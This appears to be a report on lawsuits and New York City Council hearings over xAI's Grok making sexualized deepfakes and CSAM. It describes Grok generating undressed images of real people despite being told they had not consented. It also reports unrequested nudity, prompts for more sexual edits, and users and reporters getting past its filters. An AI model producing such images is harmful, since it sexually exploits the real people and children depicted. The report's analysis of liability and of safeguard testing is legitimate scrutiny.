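The third step is the weakest. Some users surely did work to defeat the filters, but that wasn't always necessary. When Reuters tested Grok in January, its reporters told the chatbot that the people in the photographs had not consented, and Grok still complied in most attempts. In August 2025, Grok made pictures of Taylor Swift that included nudity no one had requested.

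The fourth step is also not enough to support the conclusion, because it doesn't rule out a second responsible party. If a customer orders a forged signature, both the customer and the forger can be liable. xAI would have to show that it is more like the company that made the pen than like the forger.

That comparison works fairly well for ordinary photo-editing software, where the user alone draws the false body. With Grok, the user types a few words, and xAI's model generates the whole picture on computers the company runs or rents. Unlike a pen maker, xAI can also refuse each request, but it usually can't tell whether the person pictured agreed.

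### The plaintiffs' argument

In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that opened the first of the California cases, Jane Doe, as the court papers call her, blames the product itself, which she says "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls." She and the other plaintiffs argue along these lines:

1. xAI decided what Grok could make, by training the model, permitting some sexual content and setting the filters.
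2. When a user sends a request, xAI's system produces the picture. If the user tagged @Grok on X, xAI's own account also publishes it.
3. xAI could foresee the abuse, and could have prevented much of it with safeguards that its competitors already used.
4. A company that makes something harmful is responsible if it could foresee the harm and prevent it at a reasonable cost, even if a customer asked for the thing.

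Therefore xAI is responsible, whether or not the user is too.

The second step accurately describes last winter's public threads, but it is only half true of Grok's website and apps, where xAI's model makes the picture and the user decides whether to share it.

Good evidence supports part of the third step. Competing chatbots declined the requests that Reuters tried on Grok, so better safeguards were available. On foresight, MLex quotes SpaceX's warning to investors that the "spicy" mode carried "heightened risks," including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery." But SpaceX wrote that after the scandal, and The Star notes that companies must disclose such risks whether or not they expect them to materialize. xAI's earlier privacy assessment is more useful to the plaintiffs, because in it the company mentioned sexual images made for blackmail. xAI foresaw this kind of harm, but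 perhaps not its scale.

Some plaintiffs go further and allege that xAI sought to profit from demand for these images. Doe's lawyers wrote that the company knew the danger to women and girls and had "chosen instead to capitalize" on demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). The teenagers who sued in March allege that xAI profited by limiting the feature to paying subscribers, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026). This limit is weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to reduce abuse quickly might have done the same. Internal messages from December and January would be much better evidence, and plaintiffs can usually demand them if a case gets past its early stages.

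### Hosting a photograph and producing one

American law treats a company that hosts other people's material differently from one that creates its own. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider." The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service can be protected for one item on a page but not for another.

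X only hosts the photograph that the woman posts of herself in a suit. If someone sued X over it, Section 230 would probably end the case quickly. When a man named Taddeo-Waite sued X for leaving up a graphic post by an anonymous user, a federal court in northern Texas held that the law "clearly bars" his claims.

Suppose a stranger gives Grok a photograph of someone in a suit and tells it to replace the suit with a bikini. Grok then generates both the bikini and the body in it. Section 230 protects xAI only if the whole image, including the parts Grok generated, counts as information from someone else.

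In her New York suit, Ashley St. Clair argues that material "generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." A 2008 decision about Roommates.com, a site for finding people to share a home, helps her side. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a website loses its protection from liability for users' content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content unlawful. The judges gave the example of an editor who receives a message that someone "did not steal the artwork" and deletes the word "not." The user wrote nearly all of the message, but the editor made it defamatory. An undressing edit is similar, because the original photograph was harmless.

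xAI could answer from the same decision, which protects "neutral tools" that users turn to unlawful ends. Grok follows instructions to change clothes, and on this view the user's choice of instruction is what makes the result unlawful. Another appeals court ruled for Google in 2019 after its software had turned location details from scam locksmiths into pins on a map. Changing the form of someone else's information did not make it Google's own.

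The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument, because Grok generated a body that nobody had supplied, whereas a map pin shows a location that the locksmith supplied. But a judge could reasonably give more weight to the user's instruction, especially if it described the picture in detail. Miller (2026) wrote in March, in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, that the teenagers' case could be a test. No court appears to have ruled on the question for Grok's images since then.

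Plaintiffs can also try to avoid the question by suing over the product's design, which is the company's own conduct and not something a user posted. A federal appeals court in California allowed such a claim in 2021 over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. Section 230 also doesn't affect federal criminal law, so prosecutors could still bring federal child abuse charges. Courts have generally not extended that exception to victims' civil suits.

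Even without the protection, xAI would be liable only if the plaintiffs proved negligence, a defective design or whatever else they had alleged.

### Ashley St. Clair and the fight over Texas

St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in a New York state court in January 2026, alleging that Grok created sexual images of her without her consent. She called the product a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed," and asked the court to stop xAI from making more deepfakes of her.

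On January 15, the day after X announced its bar on revealing clothing, xAI moved the case to federal court and sued St. Clair in the Northern District of Texas. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) lists the Texas suit as a contract dispute before Judge Reed O'Connor. xAI claims that St. Clair had agreed to terms of service with a forum selection clause, which specifies the court where disputes must go, and broke the contract by suing in New York.

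In April she asked O'Connor to dismiss the suit, calling it "jurisdictional bullying." In August the company asked the judge to let it proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. O'Connor does not appear to have ruled on her request, and neither court seems to have addressed who is responsible for the images.

The location of a lawsuit matters because federal courts in New York, Texas and California answer to different appeals courts, which can read Section 230 differently. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that since November 2024 X has directed users to sue it in northern Texas, although that district does not include Bastrop, where X has its headquarters.

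xAI thus relies on its terms both to blame the people who make the images and to decide where someone shown in them may sue. The second use works only against people who accepted the terms. A woman who has never used Grok or X, and whose photograph a stranger took from another website, has agreed to nothing.

### The three Doe cases in California

Three proposed class actions against xAI are easy to confuse because all are in federal court in San Jose and each has a plaintiff called Jane Doe. "Proposed" means that no judge has yet allowed the named plaintiffs to represent everyone in the same position.

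| Filed in 2026 | Case number | Who is suing | Main allegation | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 23 | 5:26-cv-00772 | People whose photographs users altered with Grok | xAI released Grok without adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes | On September 28 the judge refused to pause the case or send it to Texas |
| March 16 | 5:26-cv-02246 | Three teenagers from Tennessee, joined by two more plaintiffs in July | Grok turned real photographs of them into CSAM | The plaintiffs amended their complaint in July |
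| August 26 | 5:26-cv-09016 | A survivor of childhood sexual abuse | xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse, and Grok made new ones | The court scheduled a first conference for November 25 |

#### The January case

SpaceX says the claims include strict liability (responsibility for a defective product without proof of carelessness), negligence, nuisance and violation of privacy or publicity rights. The plaintiffs want damages, a court order requiring the company to change its conduct, and the profits xAI made from the images.

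The September ruling came on the day the City Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that xAI must keep fighting the case in California. The plaintiffs won only on where the case will be heard. A month earlier, a judge in an unrelated privacy suit had also ruled against the company's Texas clause. Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, the judge found, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

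The plaintiffs KQED describes differ too much for one clause to fit them all well. One woman posted a photograph on January 1 and says Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. A man found two altered versions of a shirtless photograph the day after he posted it. Both reported the pictures to X. Another plaintiff is not alleged to use X. She says a relative used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor, and those pictures never appeared on X.

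#### The March case

The teenagers are suing partly under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child sexual exploitation recover either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), alleges that xAI "knowingly designed, marketed, and profited from" the generator, and that some of the images came through other companies' apps that had licensed it. If so, the person who typed the request, the company behind the app and xAI could each be to blame.

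In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs also accuse xAI of obstructing a police investigation, according to Lieff Cabraser. They added Stability AI, another developer, as a defendant, alleging that it trained its freely downloadable models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards.

One plaintiff's stepfather allegedly chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other AI models. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* attributes this to the plaintiffs' lawyer, who was relaying what investigators had told the plaintiff. The evidence is thin so far, but if the investigators confirm it under oath, xAI will find it harder to argue that Grok's design made no difference because the stepfather would have made the same images anyway.

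#### The August case

The survivor alleges that Grok generated new abuse images with her likeness. She also alleges that xAI trained Grok on the original images of her abuse and then used Grok's output as further training material, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*. She wants the court to order xAI to destroy all CSAM that it allegedly generated. AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) refers to a single anonymous plaintiff. CyberScoop described the suit as coming from thousands of victims, but that number is the possible size of the class.

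Proving the first allegation would not prove the second. A user could have given Grok one of the old images to edit, and Grok could have edited it even if its training data included no images of her. *Doe v. xAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary that ChatGPT wrote, also rates the training claim as the weaker one. X's policies allow training on public posts and exchanges with Grok, so such images could have been included, but this does not show that hers were.

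Child-protection organizations have recorded hashes of the original images. If xAI kept its training data, or a list of the data's hashes, an expert could search for matches. A match would be strong evidence that the company had collected the image, but the expert would still have to show that xAI trained the model on it. A search that found no matches would prove less, because an altered copy can have a different hash.

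### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament who also appeared before the City Council that autumn, sued xAI in the High Court in June 2026. Users had prompted Grok to make sexualized images of her after she criticized Musk and the chatbot. She alleges misuse of private information and breach of British data protection law, and wants damages and a formal acknowledgment that the company acted unlawfully.

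In July she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. The High Court does not appear to have ruled.

Section 230 is an American statute and gives xAI no defense in an English claim, so the court can more directly consider the company's part in making the images. Data protection law can also cover altered pictures, as it did in the Canadian investigation.

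The order Asato wants is fairly practical, because a filter can compare each uploaded face with hers and refuse a match without having to judge consent. The filter would miss some pictures, such as those taken from an unusual angle, and a "permanent" block is hard to guarantee when the company keeps replacing its models. It could also block satire of a politician if the judge didn't limit the order to sexual images. Extending the same protection to everyone would mean collecting many people's faces, which creates another privacy problem.

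### xAI's suit against a user

On July 14, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The company alleges that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to generate CSAM, and that he wrote his prompts to defeat the safeguards. It wants unspecified damages and a permanent court order against him. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this is understood to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced.

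If the allegations are true, the defendant is the kind of user the company describes in its public statements, and a judgment against him might deter others. But a win for xAI would settle only whether he broke his contract with it, not what xAI owes to the children in the pictures, who are not parties to that contract.

The suit also carries a risk for the company. To show that the man made CSAM with Grok, xAI has to assert that Grok produced it. Plaintiffs elsewhere can point to that, and then the argument moves to how hard he had to work. If he needed elaborate prompts, the company's account looks better. If a few plain sentences were enough, his prompts become evidence that the safeguards were poor. (That summer xAI also sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, as Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reported.)

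### Suits over what the company promised

Governments have brought claims that depend less on who made the picture. On November 23, Oregon's attorney general sued X Corp., SpaceX and two companies that use the SpaceX Super Intelligence name in state court in Portland. The state alleges that they misrepresented Grok's safety features and failed to disclose known risks, in violation of Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act. Virginia filed a similar suit. Oregon's Justice Department announced both cases in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026).

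Section 230 is a weaker defense to this kind of claim because a company's statements about its own product are its own words, but the states must show that specific promises were false or misleading. For example, they could test xAI's statement that it had extended its January restrictions to the website and apps, since reporters got around those restrictions within days. But xAI said this to Canadian investigators, and Oregon would need a statement that consumers saw.

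Baltimore had sued in March under its existing consumer protection ordinances, seeking penalties, a court order or both. Its suit is a closer precedent for New York City than the state suits are, although New York's Council began by asking questions instead of going to court.

### What SpaceX disclosed to investors

SpaceX has not published a figure for its legal risk from Grok's images. Reporters have connected that risk with $530 million, a figure from the June 2026 version of the stock market filing. SpaceX had recorded that amount as of December 31, 2025, for litigation losses across the whole company that met the accounting test of being "probable and reasonably estimable." The sum is not a fine or an offer to settle.

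The filing describes the January and March class actions and the Baltimore suit, and says the defendants will defend themselves "vigorously." It gives no amount for any of these suits and says that, unless otherwise specified, SpaceX cannot reasonably estimate possible losses. Together, these statements suggest that the $530 million included little or nothing for the Grok suits, all of which began after the accounting year ended.

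Other disputes in the same note could account for much of the total. Twitter lost a patent case in which a jury awarded $105 million and the judge added $67 million in interest. The European Commission also fined X and related parties €120 million in a case unrelated to the Grok images. SpaceX is challenging both the patent award and the fine, and does not state how much of either it included in the total.

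By August the company-wide figure had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). MLex linked the costs to disputes over privacy, Grok's sexualized images and intellectual property. SpaceX may have paid out on other cases or revised its estimates for them, so the fall does not mean that the image cases had become less risky for the company. Damages in the image cases could be very large if the judges let them proceed as class actions. Under Masha's Law, 1,000 successful claimants at $150,000 each would be owed $150 million, before any punitive damages.

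## How the Council compelled SpaceXAI to testify

New York officials objected to Grok's images in January 2026, but the City Council's inquiry that autumn arose from hacking by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents had broken into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies. The Council wanted to question every major developer about such risks, and it subpoenaed SpaceXAI because the company did not reply.

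### What New York officials had already done

Kirsten Gillibrand, one of New York's two U.S. senators, sent a letter about Grok in January. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, was also among the 35 who wrote to xAI on January 26. According to the D.C. Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they wanted the company to explain how it would do four things:

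- make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM
- eliminate the images it had already produced
- take action against the users responsible, including by reporting them to the authorities
- let all X users control whether Grok can edit their content

They accepted that xAI's January measures seemed to have reduced the number of images, but wanted assurance that the reduction would last. The blocking option that X had added by March met part of the fourth demand.

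The attorneys general could not force the company to answer their letter, but they warned that Grok's images might violate state and federal laws. Two of the states that signed, Oregon and Virginia, sued in November. New York does not appear to have joined them.

Baltimore sued over Grok in March, but New York City does not seem to have taken any comparable step. In August the Council opened an investigation into four prediction markets, sites where people bet on future events, focusing on their advertising in the city, according to City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026). In mid-September Public Advocate Jumaane Williams, the city's elected watchdog, published a report on AI in general and the safeguards it needs.

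### What the Council can demand

Section 29 of the New York City Charter, the city's basic law, gives the Council its power to investigate. The full Council, sitting as a committee of the whole, and each of its standing committees can investigate the city's affairs and anything else within the Council's powers, which include passing local laws. Committees can require people to attend, testify under oath, and produce papers and other evidence. The Charter does not limit this to city employees, so a committee can also summon a private company.

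Bot Mutiny reported that Speaker Julie Menin and the Council's general counsel, Nwamaka Ejebe, issued the subpoena to SpaceXAI. The Charter gives subpoena power to committees, so a recipient could question whether the signers had a committee's authority.

Someone who objects to a subpoena of this kind must first ask the issuer to withdraw or change it, and can then ask the State Supreme Court to quash (cancel) it. SpaceXAI could have argued that the inquiry was outside the Council's powers, or that the questions were irrelevant or too broad. It could also have tried to protect trade secrets and its lawyers' advice, though a judge would be more likely to limit the questions for that reason than to excuse the company from appearing. A company cannot refuse to testify because it might incriminate itself. Elon Musk could have refused to answer particular questions, but only if his answers might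 incriminate him personally.

Menin and Ejebe seem to have had the first of these arguments in mind when they wrote the letter setting out the investigation's scope. They wrote that the investigation would assess whether new risks "warrant immediate legislative action to protect New Yorkers." That wording ties the inquiry to the Council's lawmaking and would probably have helped in court.

If a recipient ignores the subpoena, the Council can ask the State Supreme Court to order compliance. The judge then decides whether the Council had the authority to issue the subpoena. At this stage, state law makes the recipient liable for up to $50 in costs, another $50 for not complying, and any damages the refusal caused. A company that disobeys the judge's order is in contempt of court and can face much larger consequences.

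SpaceXAI is based outside New York, which complicates both steps. New York courts can generally enforce a subpoena against an out-of-state company if it does enough business in New York and was properly served. Grok has users in the city, so the Council had a reasonable argument. Its argument for compelling Musk personally was weaker, because New York subpoenas generally don't apply to people outside the state. A judge might also have had to decide which legal entity the Council meant, since the one named in Grok's terms of service changed during 2026.

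Neither side had much precedent to guide it. Menin's predecessor as Speaker, Adrienne Adams, faced calls to subpoena the police department after it missed several hearings in 2023, but the Council never did. In its *Press Releases*, the Council describes the subpoena to SpaceXAI as its first on record against a private actor.

City & State explained in August that speakers had been so reluctant to issue subpoenas because the mayor's administration could fight one and win, which would weaken the Council's later threats. A company with good lawyers could do the same. The magazine expected that if Menin did issue subpoenas, they would more likely go to corporations than to city agencies.

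### From invitations to a subpoena

Menin announced the hearing in mid-September. WNYC's *Artificial intelligence apocalypse alarms NYC Council* attributed her decision to fears of an "AI apocalypse." She wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI between September 15 and 17 and gave them until September 25 to reply.

Only Meta agreed to testify without pressure, and it promised to send a senior leader. Google and Anthropic declined. Menin then authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta, to be delivered starting at 9 a.m. on Monday. According to Stan, OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday to appear, and Anthropic agreed late that night, a few hours before its subpoena was due.

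The subpoena threat had produced three witnesses in one weekend. Alex Camarda of the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany had told City & State in August that threatening a subpoena can be more useful than issuing one. But a threat works only if the company is paying attention or expects the Council to follow through, and SpaceXAI still had not replied.

Menin subpoenaed SpaceXAI on Monday, September 28. The subpoena named Musk and the company's AI unit, and required Musk or another representative to testify on October 5. The Council warned that refusing could lead to penalties under city laws and regulations. News reports mention only testimony. If the Council did not also ask for documents, it missed a chance to get the failure rates of Grok's image filters, which a witness may not know.

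The Council's accounts of when it issued the subpoena conflict. In its summary of the October 16 hearing, the Council places the subpoena after SpaceXAI missed the first hearing. But the Council had already announced the subpoena in a September 28 news release, summarized in The Riverdale Press' *Major AI firms will testify in front of city council, Menin says* (2026), and Tissera reported it the same day. The Council may have issued a second subpoena in October, but no report mentions one, so the hearing summary is probably wrong about the order of events.

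### The empty chair on October 5

The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Its official title was "Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence." CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported that the city called it the first hearing of its kind in the nation and the world. However, U.S. senators had questioned OpenAI's chief executive under oath in 2023.

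Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, all policy officials. None of the four was a chief executive. SpaceXAI could have sent someone of similar rank and been treated like its competitors.

Menin asked the four witnesses who would be legally liable if an AI model caused deaths or serious financial harm. She concluded that none of their companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and called their answers "troubling at best." Williams asked which guardrail the companies would resist most (NYC Public Advocate (2026)). Former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about AI that people could no longer control. The Council did not hear SpaceXAI's views on these issues.

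On the morning of the hearing, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quoted a spokesperson for Menin who said that SpaceXAI had responded to the subpoena but would probably not send anyone. Neither side appears to have published the response. SpaceX did not answer CNBC's request for comment and does not seem to have publicly explained its absence since.

SpaceXAI may have stayed away because of the litigation over Grok. Lawyers suing a company can use what its representatives say under oath, and the California suits over Grok's images were still going ahead. But other AI companies came even though they face lawsuits too. SpaceXAI may also have doubted that the Council would go to court, because the Council had so rarely used its subpoena power.

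### The threat to go to court

According to Bot Mutiny, Menin said that SpaceXAI had violated the subpoena by not appearing and that the Council intended to go to court. Eight days later, on October 13, the Council announced that the company would testify that Friday. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Finally Agrees To Testify* (2026) and ABC Color's *Concejo de Nueva York califica de “poco creíbles” las respuestas de SpaceX* (2026) both link the company's appearance to the prospect of legal action.

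Menin gives the same explanation, and the timing supports it. The company ignored an invitation, then missed a hearing despite a subpoena, and agreed to appear only after Menin said the Council would go to a judge. But the company has not given its reasons, and it may also have seen less risk in appearing because four competitors had just testified without obvious damage to their businesses.

The Council does not appear to have gone to court before the company gave in, so no judge decided whether Menin and Ejebe had issued the subpoena properly, whether the inquiry was within the Council's powers, or whether a New York court could enforce the order against SpaceXAI. The next company to receive a Council subpoena can still contest all three points.

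Both sides had reasons to avoid a ruling. Losing would have made it harder for the Council to threaten anyone else, and would have forced SpaceXAI to testify anyway, under a judge's order and after more bad publicity.

### When Grok's images entered the dispute

The Council's public statements before October 16 were about AI safety in general. Some of their subjects could cover sexualized images, but the published accounts do not show the Council mentioning the images.

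| Date | Statement or event | Subjects named | Grok's images? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | Scope of the investigation, as CNBC quoted it from Menin and Ejebe's letter | Public safety, cybersecurity, economic stability, privacy, consumers, businesses | Not in the quoted passage |
| September 28 | The Council's news release, as The Riverdale Press summarized it | Warnings from whistleblowers and AI executives, and AI agents hacking government databases | No |
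| October 5 | Questions to the four companies, in published accounts | Legal liability, catastrophic risk, guardrails | No |
| October 13 | Comments to CNBC by Carmen De La Rosa, chair of the Committee on Technology | Data privacy, safeguards, whistleblower protections, federal use of Musk's technology | Not by name |
| October 16 | SpaceXAI's hearing, as BKReader described it | Grok's safeguards, safety staffing, a whistleblower's dismissal | Yes |

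Menin did not give the images as her reason for calling the hearing, and the reason she gave for the subpoena applied to any company that ignored her. The first three rows do not rule out that someone at the Council had the images in mind, and one of the 106 speakers on October 5 may have mentioned them without a reporter noting it.

De La Rosa told CNBC that the spread of Musk's technology in the federal government made it more important for SpaceXAI to answer questions. When she mentioned "safeguards", she could have meant the filters meant to stop sexualized images, the controls on the military's use of Grok, or both.

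When CNBC reported on October 13 that SpaceX would testify, its background on the company included the growing number of lawsuits over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. The Council had not yet publicly linked the lawsuits to the testimony.

The change of format also left more room to discuss Grok's images. On October 5, Menin questioned four companies about problems they all shared. At the follow-up hearing, the Committee on Technology had only one AI company to examine, and Grok's images were the best-known complaint against it. Menin showed the committee a sexualized picture of herself that Grok had made, and British lawmaker Jess Asato testified about the images that led her to sue xAI. If SpaceXAI had sent a witness on October 5, that witness would have shared the Council's attention with four others, and the Council might not have held a separate hearing about Grok.

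## The testimony of October 16 and why the Council rejected it

Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of global government affairs, answered the Council's subpoena on SpaceXAI's behalf and testified to the Committee on Technology by video on October 16. She presented the company as focused on safety but could not explain how Speaker Julie Menin had used Grok to make a sexualized picture of herself. She also said she did not know about the firing of Devin Kim, a former engineer who had sued the company and who testified at the same hearing. Menin called the testimony unacceptable and afterwards told reporters she believed the witness had lied under oath.

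Published accounts of the hearing are short, and some depend on the Council's news release. The Riverdale Press quotes the release, and BKReader seems to follow it closely. The Council had threatened to go to court to get this witness, so its release may favor the exchanges that went badly for her. The Spanish news agency EFE also covered the hearing, in a story that Calibre800 carried as *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX SOBRE LOS RIESGOS* (2026). *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), in The Korea Daily, cites coverage by the New York television station PIX11.

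### What the company's witness said

The best-known phrase from the hearing, "strict controls," comes from one of Menin's questions. According to the release, Menin said that Grok had let her make a sexualized picture of herself "within seconds," and asked how the controls had allowed it. Menin was presumably repeating the description given by the witness, Castillo Madrid, but no account explains which controls the witness meant. They could have been Grok's refusal training, its filters, its limits on accounts or the company's written rules. Without knowing which, the Council could not check whether they were strict.

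Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance." She did not directly address the images, according to BKReader.

Her offer could have been useful, because any records SpaceXAI kept should show what Menin typed, whether she supplied a photograph, which checks the software ran and how they scored the request. Engineers could then work out whether a filter had missed the picture or no filter covered that kind of request. But the Council would not learn from one picture how often Grok makes others like it. In June, X and xAI had agreed to give Canada's Privacy Commissioner quarterly statistics on how well their safeguards worked, so the company had reason to collect such figures. No account mentions a Council member asking for them.

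The other reported gap in her testimony concerned Kim. BKReader reports that Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she was unaware of his termination and of the allegations he had raised, and Kang's account agrees. EFE's version differs slightly, reporting that Menin complained the witness had avoided commenting on the firing. The difference matters because only in the first version did she make a factual claim, which could be false.

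Council member Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the committee, said that AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" about privacy, guardrails, whistleblower protections and the risk of AI acting on its own. The Riverdale Press headline applied the remark to SpaceXAI, but De La Rosa spoke of companies in the plural and may also have meant the four that testified on October 5. The accounts do not list the individual questions.

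### Menin's picture as evidence

#### When and how she made it

Menin most likely made the picture before the hearing and described it there, and she may or may not have displayed it. In the release, she tells the witness about something she had already done, and EFE reported that she said she had confirmed within seconds that Grok would generate such images with her face. BKReader wrote that she "demonstrated" during the hearing that Grok could generate the picture, which sounds like a live test but could also describe presenting an earlier result.

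None of the reports gives the date of the picture, the account she used, or whether she used X, the Grok app or the website. If she made it in October, it is one of the few publicly reported failures since SpaceXAI released a new image model in August, but a picture from January would reveal little about the safeguards that Castillo Madrid was defending.

EFE reported that Grok also offered Menin options to make the results more sexual. These could have been the "spicy" setting or suggestions for the next edit, and either would fit the app or website better than a public reply from the @Grok account. But this is weak evidence about the interface, because Grok can also suggest a next step in the text of a reply.

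Only EFE mentions those options. If its report is right, they are a more serious problem than the picture itself, because the company chose to encourage users to go further by offering a more sexual version of a real person's picture, while a filter that misses a request fails to stop something the user already wanted.

#### Which rule it broke

The accounts call the picture "sexualized" and do not mention nudity. Which of the company's restrictions failed depends on what Menin asked for and whether she supplied a photograph.

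| What Menin may have done | What the picture would show |
| --- | --- |
| Had Grok edit a photograph to put her in a bikini or similar clothing | The bar on revealing clothing, which xAI said it had extended to every version of Grok in January, did not work |
| Had Grok edit a photograph to put her in a sexual pose, fully clothed | The January bar did not cover the request, but SpaceXAI's August policy against showing real people in a sexual context did |
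| Typed her name without supplying a photograph | The January restrictions probably did not apply in New York, though the August policy might |

EFE's reference to the Speaker's own face suggests that she supplied a photograph, but Grok might be able to draw such a well-known politician from her name alone.

Menin agreed to the picture, so it was not nonconsensual. The test was still fair, because the same request from a stranger would have given Grok the same input. By using her own likeness, she also avoided sexualizing anyone else.

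#### What one success proves

One picture proves that Grok could fail on a request of that kind. If Menin typed a plain instruction, the picture also weakens the company's usual explanation that people get such pictures by working hard to defeat the safeguards. The accounts do not include her exact words, but "within seconds" leaves little time for elaborate tricks.

It doesn't establish how often Grok fails, and even as a hint it depends on how many times she tried. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of producing a forbidden picture, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one in *k* attempts is:

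P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of failure per request | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A failure rate as low as 1% would be hard to believe if Menin succeeded on her first attempt, but quite possible if she needed 20. "Within seconds" suggests few attempts, though it might describe only how long Grok took to produce the picture that worked.

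There is also a selection effect. If Grok had refused, Menin would have had no picture to tell the committee about, and other members or their staff may have tried and failed without mentioning it. The hearing could therefore have gone the same way whether Grok refused such requests often or rarely.

The Council could easily have run a better test. If each of its 51 members had made two requests with their own photograph and recorded every result, it would have had 102 attempts, more than Reuters made in either of its January rounds. If about half had succeeded, the margin of error would have been roughly 10 percentage points. If none had succeeded, the true success rate would probably have been below 3%. These calculations also assume independent attempts, so the requests would have to vary. The company would have found it much harder to answer such a test with an offer to look into one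 specific instance.

Menin's picture is more convincing alongside Reuters' tests in January, when Grok complied with most requests. Those tests came before the August model, so they don't show how often Grok failed in October, but they make it less likely that Menin had found a rare failure.

### Devin Kim's testimony and lawsuit

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and moved into a leadership position within months. According to Kang, he told the Council that he had built systems used to train and develop Grok. He said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had answered that safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. He also alleged that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. Kang's article is a translation from Korean, so Kim's exact words may have been different.

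His most specific claim to the committee was that only three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5%) worked on AI safety training while he was there. BKReader does not explain what that work included, but it was probably training the model to refuse dangerous requests. If so, the figure leaves out people who built filters, reviewed images or handled complaints, as well as X's separate safety team.

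The figure is also too old to show how many people worked on safety in October 2026. Kim left in September 2025, before X introduced the editing button, before the surge of sexualized pictures and before SpaceX bought the company. SpaceXAI could easily have answered it with a current number, but no account reports that Castillo Madrid gave one.

One part of Kim's testimony concerned images. He told the committee that the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, according to EFE, which reported the phrase in Spanish. The claim is plausible, since the "spicy" setting was already public by August 2025, when Kim still worked there. Musk has also said that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults. But EFE does not report whether Kim meant imaginary people or real ones.

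Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. He alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carried Reuters' report. He claims in the suit that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law in ways ranging "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction."

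Kim mostly blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rather than Musk. According to the suit, Musk, the chief executive, expected the company to carry out appropriate safety testing, but Ba ignored his directions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. It says Ba then fired Kim abruptly, just before Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety.

California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, even if they tell only their bosses. Someone who complains only that a product is dangerous has a weaker claim, which is probably why Kim's lawyers connected his warnings with particular areas of law. 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, lists these as internet regulation, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives.

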